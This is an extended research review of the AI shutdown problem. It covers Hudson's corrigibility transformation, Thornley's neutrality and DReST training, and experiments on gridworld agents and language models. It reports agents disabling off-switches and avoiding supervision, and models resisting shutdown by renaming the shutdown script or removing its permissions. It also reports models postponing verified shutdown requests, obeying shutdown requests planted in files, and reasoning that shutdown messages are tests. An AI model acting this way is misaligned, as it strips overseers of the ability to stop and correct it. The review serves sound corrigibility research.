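Hudson's corrigibility transformation, first published in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, takes an ordinary goal and builds a new one from it:

1. Every action $a$ now comes in two versions. With $a_1$ the agent accepts any command that arrives during the action, and with $a_0$ it refuses. Refusing carries no penalty.
2. For each action, the agent estimates $Q(s,a_0)$, the discounted reward it would earn under the original goal if it refused now and went on pursuing that goal.
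3. The agent receives this whole estimate as its reward for choosing either version, after it has chosen and before the action begins. The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so later rewards don't count.
4. Choosing the accepting version earns a small bonus, $\delta$.

The new reward is therefore

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot[i=1].$$

Short-sightedness alone would not be enough. If the agent immediately received the original value of each action, disabling the shutdown button would still score well because it protects the original goal. An agent that can refuse without penalty has no need to disable the button. Scoring both versions as refusals then makes accepting as good as refusing, and the bonus breaks the tie.

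Hudson's gridworld, described earlier, shows the effect on the choice between the direct route and the detour to the disabling button. Suppose the direct route takes five steps and the detour nine, and treat each route as a single action. The other numbers come from Hudson's experiments: the target is worth 32, $\gamma$ is 0.95, the tile sends a command 90% of the time and $\delta$ is 8.

| Route and response | Original goal | Transformed goal |
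|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 24.76 | 24.76 |
| Direct, accept | 2.48 | 32.76 |
| Button first, refuse | 20.17 | 20.17 |
| Button first, accept | 20.17 | 28.17 |

Under the transformed goal, the agent takes the direct route and accepts a shutdown command if one comes. It earns the bonus whether or not it receives a command, so the bonus adds the same amount to both routes and the agent gains nothing by triggering a command. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same result, because the bonus doesn't have to outweigh the reward for the task.

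### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible when the agent's best actions would stay the same even if commands sent through a designated channel had no effect on its goal. This definition is narrower than the five conditions of Soares and colleagues. Under Theorem 3.1, the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to which goal the agent has. Up to the first command, an agent pursuing the transformed goal can also earn as much under the original goal as the original agent would.

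The proof is that every score is calculated as if the agent refuses to shut down, and refusing leads to the same outcome whether or not the channel works. The claim about performance also requires that the world respond only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. This assumption would fail if people trusted a corrigible agent more, but that would probably help the agent.

The theorem extends to POMDPs if the agent can fully observe its own goal. The proof replaces the hidden state of the world with the agent's belief about it, as Kaelbling and colleagues do. The condition excludes an agent that can't tell whether an earlier command has already replaced its goal. Value learners seem to meet it, because they know their reward function $R(s,a,\theta)$ and are unsure only of $\theta$, which can count as part of the hidden state.

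The theorem doesn't require the original goal to be right. After the transformation, Carey's faulty agent would still walk into the button state, but it would accept the shutdown command there. Carey's hard-coded agent does the same, but it would give up a little reward to avoid the button state. The transformed agent would have no reason to, because it assumes it will refuse the command, so the command can't lower the value of any route.

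Hudson also proves that the transformed agent lets people interrupt an action partway through. This depends on the agent receiving its reward before the action begins. An agent rewarded for completing a crane lift would prefer lifts that people were unlikely to interrupt. Hudson shows that if the agent has enough actions to choose from, any goal that avoids creating this preference must reward the agent for its choice of action rather than for the result.

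### Blocking, learning and short-sightedness

The agent in the gridworld leaves the button alone only because reaching it takes a longer route. If pressing the button took no extra time, the agent would be indifferent to pressing it, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that disrupting the command channel reduces the agent's reward at least slightly. But if the button lay on a shortcut of four steps, that route would score 34.06 and the agent would press the button. Carey found the same weakness in utility indifference.

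An agent that builds other agents poses a similar problem, since it may save time by leaving out their stop routines. Hudson extends the transformation by letting the agent also refuse commands given to the agents it creates, and by penalising the creation of incorrigible ones. The penalty is larger than any possible difference in task value. This works if the designers can list the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves a full definition of these actions to later work and suggests starting with those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

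The agent must also learn what happens after a refusal, which an obedient agent never sees. Hudson's training algorithm uses a second network output, called a critic, to predict the value of each action. Early in training, designers could let "accept" take effect only some of the time. When no command arrives, the accept and refuse versions of an action have the same result, so one experience can train the critic on both. But when a command arrives, someone has to let the agent keep running, which is safe in a simulator but may not be in the outside world. Starting from a pretrained model that already predicts the world well would shorten this period but probably not eliminate it.

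The agent must also expect to lose nothing by refusing. If it comes to believe that people sometimes respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the direct route loses value, because the agent scores that route as if it had refused the command. Once the agent thinks that more than about 21% of refusals would end in a power cut, the detour scores higher. The agent then presses the button and "accepts" commands that can no longer reach it. Real operators probably would cut the power, and a capable model would predict this, so the critic's predictions have to assume that they wouldn't.

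The assumption that the agent ignores later rewards is the hardest to check. Suppose the agent is about to step onto the tile, with the target one step beyond it. Accepting commands earns a bonus of 8 now but has a 90% chance of losing the next step's reward of 38.4. If the agent gave that reward a weight of 0.24 instead of 0, it would do better to refuse. If the bonus were 0.01, a weight of 0.0004 would be enough. So a tiny bonus works in the theorem, but a designer who doubts that the agent completely ignores later rewards needs a large one.

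Hudson argues that networks may learn to be short-sighted by default, since something in training would have to produce a long-term goal. But the critic has to predict long-term results, and Hudson recommends that it share most of its network with the part that chooses actions. Also, "take the action with the highest predicted value" and "reach the target" lead to the same moves until a shutdown command arrives. A network that learned to reach the target would have the original goal and therefore the same reason to refuse the command.

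Some critics doubt that trained models pursue their reward. Hudson answers that training would still favour accepting shutdown, because accepting always gets more reward than refusing. This argument is better than the one about defaults, since it doesn't depend on what goal the network has learned. But it is weaker than the theorem, because it supports predictions only for situations similar to those in training.

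### Training an agent to be neutral about length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving the agent preferences only between histories of the same length, a condition called POST. A history runs from the start until shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent might prefer making five paperclips in one step to making four in one step, but have no preference between either of these and making a hundred paperclips in two steps.

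"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Designers therefore need to train the agent to choose randomly between lengths while doing its task well at each length.

Ordinary training in a fully observed MDP won't reliably produce this, because some fixed choice of action in each state is always optimal. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, solve the problem by hiding information from the agent. It plays the same small game many times in a row without being able to tell which round it is in or what it did before. In gridworlds with coins to collect, the reward for a coin of value $c$ is

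$$\lambda^{\,n-N/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of rounds already played, $n$ is how many of them had the length the agent has now chosen, and $m$ is the maximum coin value the agent could collect in a round of that length. The number of available lengths is $k$, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This reward is called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories".

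Suppose the best available coin is worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one. Dividing by $m$ converts both values to 1, so long rounds have no built-in advantage. A coin worth 1 in a short round becomes 0.5, so the agent still has a reason to collect the best coin. With $\lambda=0.9$, the reward in the first round is multiplied by 1. In the second round, the multiplier is 0.949 for repeating the same length and 1.054 for switching. After ten long rounds, it is 0.59 for another long round and 1.69 for a short one.

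Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't know what it did last time. Over two rounds, always choosing the same length earns 1.949, while choosing each length with probability one half earns 2.001. The best available policy is therefore to pick a length at random and then collect the best coin for that length.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also makes an agent defer by withholding information from it, but the agent loses its reason to defer as it learns the goal. Under DReST, the agent needs to lack the information only during training. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that DReST roughly halved how often two language models gave something up to influence when they would shut down.

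### Why a neutral agent would not pay to avoid shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random how long to run before shutdown wouldn't necessarily resist shutdown half the time, because agents in the real world don't choose between definite lengths. Resisting might fail, and an agent that doesn't resist might stay on anyway, so both options leave every length possible and differ only in how likely each length is. A competent agent would never give any length a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could then raise it.

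Suppose a wheel decides which ice cream flavour a customer gets. If they have no preference between the flavours, they won't pay a dollar to make one more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths shouldn't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley proves that such an agent chooses whichever option is better at some lengths and worse at none.

Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting loses one paperclip now but makes a second step of production more likely:

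| | Total if shut down after one step | Total if shut down after two steps | Probability of a second step | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown, but a neutral agent compares the totals at each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, and allows it. Its goal is as bad as before, but it has no reason to stay on to pursue that goal.

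To handle cases where each option is better at a different length, Thornley adds further conditions and derives a rule called Neutrality+. The agent adds up each option's expected utility at every length, ignoring how likely the lengths are, and picks the option with the highest sum. Suppose exploiting an opportunity earns a user 1 now and nothing later, while investing earns nothing now and 3 on the second step. Over lengths of one and two steps, exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect when it is shut down, although it may know that it can.

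These results assume that resisting always uses resources the agent could have used to pursue its goal. Thornley expects this to hold almost always, and suggests that people make resistance use more resources where they can. The exceptions include accidents, such as an agent that builds a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best site. Several independent ways to stop the agent would make such an accident much less likely to prevent shutdown.

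### Small probabilities and hidden facts

Hudson objects that a neutral agent acts as if it were certain to persist through a shutdown command, even when the chance is very small. In the investment example, if a command has arrived and the chance of a second step is only 0.001, exploiting is worth 1 on average and investing 0.003. The scores are still 2 and 3, so the agent invests. Such an agent may spend its last step on a project it will almost certainly never finish, when it should be doing something useful only at shutdown, such as lowering a crane's load safely.

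Thornley doesn't answer this objection directly but describes a way to reduce the problem. Designers can train the agent to give less weight to utility at some lengths than at others, so that it acts as if those lengths were less likely. If the second step had a weight of 0.001, the agent would exploit. But the weight on a length stays the same when a command arrives, while the probability of that length may fall from 0.99 to 0.001, so no fixed weight is right both before and after the command. The agent doesn't rule out any length, which keeps it from resisting at random but also lets the improbable length affect its choice.

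The length of a run can also be evidence about something the agent can't observe. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that resists shutdown and survives would take this as a sign of its power, and so expect to make 10 paperclips on the second step. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3, so an agent following Neutrality+ resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be stronger evidence of power. If that raised the expected total to 11, the agent would choose the weaker resistance, which in the example raises its chance of a second step only from 10% to 10.01%. Thornley adds that surviving without resisting might also be good news, since it would suggest that people will let the agent pursue its goals. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on how the agent interprets its survival and not on neutrality itself.

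A related problem, known as managing the news, appears when the agent can make plans before learning a hidden fact. Suppose an agent earns a total of 2 on its first two steps, and a coin toss decides whether its third step would earn 0 or 3. If the result is good (3), people will probably shut the agent down before the third step. The agent could build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only after a good result. The robot doesn't change what the agent earns in two-step runs, but it makes good results more common among three-step runs, which raises the average total for those runs from 2.5 to 3.33.

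The agent therefore builds the robot if it loses nothing by doing so. Thornley argues that the loss would usually deter it, and that a neutral agent would build the robot in the way that loses it the least, which would often be easy to notice. In this example, a loss above about 0.42 is enough to deter the agent. If the prize were 300 instead of 3, the loss would have to exceed about 42. In the basic example, an arbitrarily small loss deters the agent from resisting, but here the necessary loss grows with the prize.

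### Is the loss of performance worth it?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either be jailed or not, and that in both cases he is better off having kept the money. The tax dodger overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each possible length of run without considering that it could obtain a longer one.

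Thornley responds to this kind of objection with a case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone demands $10 to protect a parked car. The owner would be mistaken to refuse on the grounds that the $10 is lost whether or not the windscreen gets broken, since they would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a broken one. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one, so it isn't failing to get something it wants.

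This answers the criticism that the agent reasons badly, but Thorstad also objects that users get less from it. Suppose a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and the agent can collect one coin if the run is short or two if it is long. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins, while a neutral agent presses it at random half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance is strong enough to justify it.

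The coin example probably overstates the loss, because people who want a longer run can let the agent continue without needing it to arrange this. A more serious loss arises when the agent's behaviour affects whether people want to keep it running. Thornley gives an example in which an agent can earn its user 1 by honest work or 2 by stealing. It earns another 100 if people leave it on, which they do with probability 0.99 after honest work and 0.01 after theft. Stealing earns more whether the run is short or long, so the neutral agent steals, although the user can expect 100 from honest work and only 3 from theft.

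Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down, because it won't resist, and retrain it to value stealing less. They can repeat this until it behaves well, so only neutrality has to be right the first time. This is an advantage over designs in which the first mistake may leave people with an agent they can't switch off. But the reply is much less reassuring if a single reckless act could do irreversible harm. A neutral agent also has less reason than an ordinary one to avoid such acts, because the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it.

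### When the command or the length is uncertain

The transformed agent decides to accept commands before it knows whether one will arrive. It doesn't have to judge how likely a command is, whether a signal is genuine, or whether people have a good reason for sending it. Instead, the designers have to make sure the channel is reliable. With the faulty receiver described at the start, about 84% of the agent's shutdowns would be false alarms.

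A neutral agent also has no reason to resist a command it doubts. But as Thornley notes, it won't give up reward either to prevent its own shutdown or to cause it. Neutrality therefore gives it no reason to obey a command that works only if the agent gives up reward to power down. The proposal seems to need either a switch that works without the agent's help or separate training to comply.

Neither agent responds properly to news about how long it will keep running. The transformed agent scores its actions as if nobody will ever stop it, so it may begin a ten-day project the evening before a planned shutdown. Thornley makes this criticism of Armstrong's and Holtman's designs, and it applies to Hudson's too. The neutral agent can act as if early shutdown were likely, but only to the degree its designers chose in advance.

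Both designs also depend on what counts as a command. Hudson's guarantee covers only designated channels, and Hudson wants the agent to be free to disable others, since an outsider might use them. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so that a robot will still take care not to get hit by a car. Under this definition, if people pull the plug without sending the signal, that counts as an event like the car accident, which the agent may give something up to prevent.

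## Experiments with trained agents

The theorems on shutdown describe agents that have found the best policy for their reward. Training often doesn't find that policy, and it can leave an agent with habits that its reward doesn't explain. So some researchers have trained agents and tested what they do when someone tries to stop them.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of small environments for such tests. In the off-switch environment, an agent walks to a goal across a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it, and pressing a button off the route disables the tile. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives the payoffs as 42 for walking straight to the goal without interruption and 38 for pressing the button first. An agent that takes interruptions into account will press the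 button, because the direct route yields 42 only half the time.

Leike and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. According to DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems*, A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight to the goal. This fits Orseau and Armstrong's theory, since Rainbow is a form of Q-learning. The tile freezes the agent by force, so the test shows whether an agent interferes with its off switch but not whether it would obey a command it could refuse.

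### A gridworld with commands the agent can refuse

Hudson added the option to refuse commands. In the first of two gridworld experiments, the agent has to cross two tiles to reach its target. Each tile shuts the agent down 90% of the time unless the agent has pressed that tile's button. One tile represents the designated channel and the other an unauthorised one, and the agent can refuse commands only from the designated channel. The intended behaviour is to disable the unauthorised tile, leave the designated one working, and accept any command from it.

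The target is again worth 32, and bumping into a wall loses 0.5. At each step a small neural network chooses a direction and whether to accept shutdown. Hudson trained it in five ways:

- with the ordinary reward;
- with an extra 2 for shutting down on request;
- with an extra 128 for shutting down on request;
- with the ordinary reward but no option to refuse;
- with the transformed goal and its bonus of 8 for accepting.

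Hudson trained each version from 64 random starting points, then tested each agent once in each of four environments that differed in which tiles were already disabled. The results with both tiles active were as follows.

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Pressed the designated tile's button | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 4 of 64 | 50 | 7 | 56 |
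| Extra 2 for shutting down | 4 | 50 | 7 | 55 |
| Extra 128 for shutting down | 6 | 48 | 7 | 55 |
| No option to refuse | 0 | 0 | 40 | 31 |
| Transformed goal | 57 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The transformed agents accepted every shutdown command that reached them, which came to 89% of runs because commands come only 90% of the time. The agents with the ordinary reward accepted shutdown in 6% of runs. They received a command in 54 runs and accepted it in 4. When the designated tile was already off, the transformed agents reached the target in all 64 runs, so learning to accept commands hadn't made them worse at the task.

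The agents that couldn't refuse are a trained version of Carey's hard-coded agent. In 62.5% of runs they disabled the designated channel before crossing it, and none of them ever shut down through it. When the unauthorised tile was already off, leaving only one button to consider, 80% disabled the designated channel. Once obeying was compulsory, training on a reward that didn't include shutdown was enough to teach them to avoid commands.

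### How much of the refusal came from pretraining

The refusal figures are less clear-cut because all five kinds of agent started out inclined to refuse shutdown. Before the agents learned from their own experience, Hudson trained them on 512 demonstrations of good routes, in which every action refused shutdown. This training also raised the probability of the version of each action that accepted shutdown, but by less.

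The agents with the extra 128 could earn four times the value of the target by accepting a command, yet they refused in 48 of 64 runs. In theory, they should even have kept stepping back onto the tile until a command came, but Hudson never saw this happen. They refused because they had barely tried anything else, not because of their reward. Agents with the ordinary reward may have refused partly for the same reason, even though refusing is their best policy.

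The transformed agents overcame the same start, though perhaps not only because of their incentives. They earned their bonus at every step on which they chose to accept, whether or not a command came. The extra 128 was available only at one tile and only after a command, so an agent that refused by habit would rarely have discovered it. The transformation is therefore easier to learn from, which is a practical advantage, but the gap between 57 and 6 acceptances reflects both how quickly agents learn from each reward and what behavior it encourages.

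Hudson's second experiment avoids the problem, because its pretraining reinforced accepting and refusing equally. An agent collects fruit and earns 1 for each piece, ripe or unripe. Half of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking a supervised piece has a 90% chance of triggering an update. If the agent accepts the update, its policy is replaced with one that picks only ripe fruit. The ordinary agent has a reason to refuse, because the new policy would collect less fruit in total. Hudson trained each version of the agent from 32 starting points and tested it on 1,024 random layouts for 32 steps each.

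The ordinary agents refused the command about 95% of the time. Pretraining gave them no bias towards refusal, so the reward is by far the best explanation. As before, the agents that couldn't refuse avoided the command. When fruit was plentiful, they picked 5.15 pieces of unsupervised unripe fruit per run but only 0.33 pieces of supervised unripe fruit, though the two were equally common. They also picked a third fewer pieces of ripe fruit than the ordinary agents, so avoiding supervision hurt their performance.

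Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting updates, worth 64, worked almost as well as the transformation. Agents with that reward accepted an update in 96% of runs, and transformed agents in 98%. When fruit covered only a fifth of the tiles instead of three fifths, the figures were 74% and 95%. In the main text, Hudson attributes the large reward's weaker results to the command-seeking that the theory predicts, saying that these agents often passed up a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one. In the appendix, however, Hudson says that they didn't show the command-seeking policy and blames the rarity of the reward. A designer who looked only at acceptance rates would have had trouble telling the two rewards apart when fruit was plentiful.

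Both experiments tested agents in the kind of environment they had trained in. The results support the claim that a network can learn the transformed goal, but they don't show whether it would still accept commands in an unfamiliar environment.

### What the simulations leave visible

The agent in Hudson's first gridworld can see the whole grid, including a record of which tiles are disabled. The commands come at random, so the agent learns nothing from them about the state of the world or what people want, and it overlooks no evidence when it refuses one. The experiment therefore tests incentives under full information, and the problems that Carey and Garber et al. describe can't arise in it.

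Other simulations, such as those by Milli and colleagues and by Benavoli and colleagues, hide something from the agent but don't include a shutdown command. There appears to be no published simulation in which an agent trains with a partial view of the world and then receives shutdown commands based on what only the human can see.

Such an experiment would not be hard to build. A designer could put a hazard near the target that only a simulated human can see, and reuse the probabilities and payoffs from the earlier worked example. Agents trained with a hazard in one run out of ten should learn to obey the command, while agents trained with one in a hundred should learn to ignore it. Moving the second group to the more dangerous setting would then show how long a wrong prior persists as the agents encounter evidence against it.

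### Agents trained to be neutral about shutdown

Cullen and colleagues tested DReST, which trains an agent to choose at random between short and long runs by hiding its record of earlier rounds. Earlier work had tried DReST only on simple agents that learned one gridworld at a time, so it was unclear whether the behaviour would carry over to environments the agent hadn't seen.

In the new gridworlds, the agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 layouts, tested them on 200 others, and scored them on usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the run length it chose. Neutrality measures how random that choice is, from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length to 1 for an agent that chooses each of two lengths half the time.

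| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

PPO and A2C are two standard learning algorithms. The ordinary agents did better on the layouts they had trained on and worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random keeps the DReST agents from memorising particular layouts. A neutrality of 0.75 is further from an even split than it may look, because an agent in a single gridworld would get that score by choosing one length 79% of the time.

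The definition of usefulness also limits what the scores show. An agent that takes the short run and collects its one small coin gets the full score of 1, even if the long run offered a much larger coin. The neutral agent in Thorstad's example, which loses half of the large prizes, would also score 1. The results count against the worry that DReST might make agents incompetent, but not against Thorstad's objection that users would get less from them.

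Cullen and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written prompts. Each prompt offered a short run and a long run, with a good and a bad option for each. Before training, Qwen chose a long run 99.5% of the time and Llama 79% of the time. After training, both were within two percentage points of an even split on kinds of task they hadn't trained on, and they almost never chose a bad option.

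The harder test was whether models trained to choose randomly between definite lengths would also decline to give something up to avoid shutdown. The prompts had the same structure as the earlier paperclip example, so an ordinary maximiser would always influence shutdown, while a perfectly neutral agent never would.

| | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before | After | Prompts on which it was the likeliest choice, before | After |
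|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 30% | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The trained Qwen would hardly ever influence its shutdown if it always gave its most likely answer. But language models usually pick their answers partly at random, and Qwen would then still influence its shutdown in about three cases out of ten.

In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could choose to influence a human overseer, and DReST cut the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%. That result was hard to interpret because a model trained throughout to split its choices evenly might come out near 50% on any question with two answers. The later figures are better evidence because Llama started below 50% and fell further.

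The later version also includes controls, on which the two models behaved differently. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when doing so raised the score for every length of run, and was close to indifferent when it made no difference to those scores, as neutrality predicts. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better for every length. It seems to have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone". That may be safe, and some designers may even prefer it, but Thornley's theorems are about a different preference.

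These prompts test whether a model would act in advance to change when it shuts down. None of them contains a shutdown command, so a model could pass them all and still ignore one.

### Language models with unfinished work

The maths-problem experiment by Schlatter and colleagues includes an instruction to stop and, Thorstad reports, covered thirteen models. The three most capable usually resisted shutdown. An instruction to allow shutdown stopped nearly all of this resistance except in Grok 4, which still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with its task.

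Thorstad objects that this experiment used a single task in which nobody was at risk of harm, and that the problem was largely with one model out of thirteen. The first objection is fair if the experiment is meant to show that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The second is fair only for the runs in which models were told to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all usually resisted, and users won't always think to include it.

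In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the Google DeepMind team describes running its own version of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model receives the shutdown warning with the third problem but has to submit all its answers at the end, so if it complies, it never submits them. The team ran each variant 1,000 times.

| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
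| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and asking for the next problem is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after submitting its answers | 100% |

The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. Saving results or trying to submit early counted as failures, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that the model sabotaged its shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Some failures in the second row were more serious. Even when instructed to comply, the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run.

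With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which is good for a maths exercise but could still be too high for an agent that runs millions of times a day. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. It also tested the clarified instructions written by Schlatter's group, which worked less well, even in DeepMind's own environment. Hudson likewise found that language models mostly stopped trying to escape shutdown when a prompt described the transformed goal, though the description also told them to leave the monitor running.

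The DeepMind team concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. If the model wanted to keep existing for its own sake, telling it that a newer model would replace it should have made some difference.

A commenter on the team's post objected that the model works out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, which is the reasoning that people worried about shutdown resistance expect. The commenter argued that explicit instructions outweigh this reasoning for now but may not in models trained more on long tasks, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that would help with a task. One of the investigators answered that reasoning "I have been asked to do this, and shutdown would prevent it" differs from having a general tendency, acquired in training, to stay on. The experiment is consistent with the first kind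 of reasoning alone.

The commenter's point about the mechanism is persuasive, because the narrower kind of reasoning is enough to make an agent refuse to shut down when its reward doesn't address shutdown. But the investigator is right that we can learn very little from the experiment about how the same models would behave without a task from a user.

### Shutdown requests in the middle of real work

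Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, test models on recordings of agents at work rather than on a single invented scenario. They cut a recording off at some point, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to continue from there. The recordings come from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents.

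The request takes one of six forms:

- a plain instruction to stop;
- an emergency halt from a human overseer;
- a production failure that needs the computing resources;
- a scheduled shutdown;
- news that the requesting team has cancelled the task;
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget, with an order to stop.

The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 recordings from each source. They tried all six requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

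Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The rates varied widely by model and by request. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of trials and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 8.5%, while Fable 5 complied every time. On SWE-chat, Qwen ignored or put off a plain instruction to stop in 18.2% of trials, compared with an average of 6.1% across all six requests.

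On SWE-chat, 61% of failures, or roughly 180 of 21,000 trials, came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the shutdown request was genuine. On a benchmark task, Kimi K3 also confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was authentic, then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop and then selected "postpone", which looks more like confusion about the options than resistance.

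In most failures on the benchmarks, the model issued its next command without openly refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

### When a model can't tell who sent the request

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran the same requests as plain text, with nothing to show who sent them. They also planted a request inside files and query results that a model would read while working, where an attacker might put one. The right response to a planted request is to carry on with the task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench tasks.

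| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a command whose authenticity is hidden. A model that doubts such a request can ignore it and risk disobeying its operator, or stop and let anyone who can edit a file switch it off. Qwen mostly erred by ignoring requests, and Gemini by stopping. Fable 5 went from ignoring 23% of requests to ignoring none once it could check them, as one would expect from an agent that was willing to stop but unsure whether anyone with authority had asked.

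The trade-off isn't complete, because models can use where a request appears as evidence of who sent it. The planted requests all used the wording of the overseer's emergency halt. The models had no way to verify either kind of request, but they stopped 96.9% of the time when that wording arrived as an ordinary unsigned request, and only 29% of the time (64 of 224 cases) when it was planted in a file or query result.

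The improvement cannot all be attributed to the signature check, because the version with the check also gave models a list of permitted responses, named the trusted operator and reminded them that they could verify the request. DeepMind's results suggest that explaining how to comply can make a large difference without cryptography. Testing a version with the same explanation but no signature would separate the two effects.

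### Task value, doubt and suspicion of a test

If models keep working because they value finishing, they should stop more readily when finishing has lost its value, and they did. Telling models that the task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three of Biyani's datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time when the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers. In the obedience inequality, continuing was then worth about as much as being off. By contrast, telling models to stop because the token budget was nearly gone produced the most failures on SWE-bench. In one response, Kimi treated the order as a reason to hurry and apply its fix.

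The timing of failures fits this explanation less well. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 for finishing a task is worth 3.5 ten steps before the end and 9 one step before it, so an agent that values finishing should be hardest to stop near the end. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% early in the recording to 1.2% late, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. But the failure rate stayed flat on SWE-chat and peaked in the middle on Terminal-Bench, where Qwen's fell from 21.6% at the start to 2.9% at the end, largely because Qwen called the request suspicious less often.

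The most common explanation models gave on Terminal-Bench was doubt about who sent the request. It appeared in 39% of failures, and most of these came from Qwen. The models could have settled such doubts by checking the signature, but few did. They cited putting the task first in another 22% of failures there and in 26% on SWE-chat. These figures come from a separate model that labelled the responses, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason doesn't establish what caused the behaviour. On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in 52% of failures.

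Even a reliable record of a model's motives wouldn't show that reward caused its behaviour. The task in a prompt is an instruction, and whatever value a model puts on completing it comes from training that outside researchers can't see. Showing that a reward causes resistance requires changing the reward and keeping everything else the same. Hudson and Cullen and colleagues did this with small networks and models of eight billion parameters, and behaviour changed in roughly the direction the theory predicts. Experiments on the large commercial models vary only the instructions. They can show that clearer wording removes most resistance in a particular setting, but not why unclear wording leads some models to keep working and others to stop.

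Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. In a third of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro received no advance warning and failed to comply, it considered that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. After a warning, it failed less often, but it considered this possibility in 89% of those failures. A model that thinks it is supposed to outwit the shutdown script has misread what the human wants, and its resistance is a poor guide to what it would do if it took the message at face value. Suspicion could also make a model obey because it thinks someone is watching.

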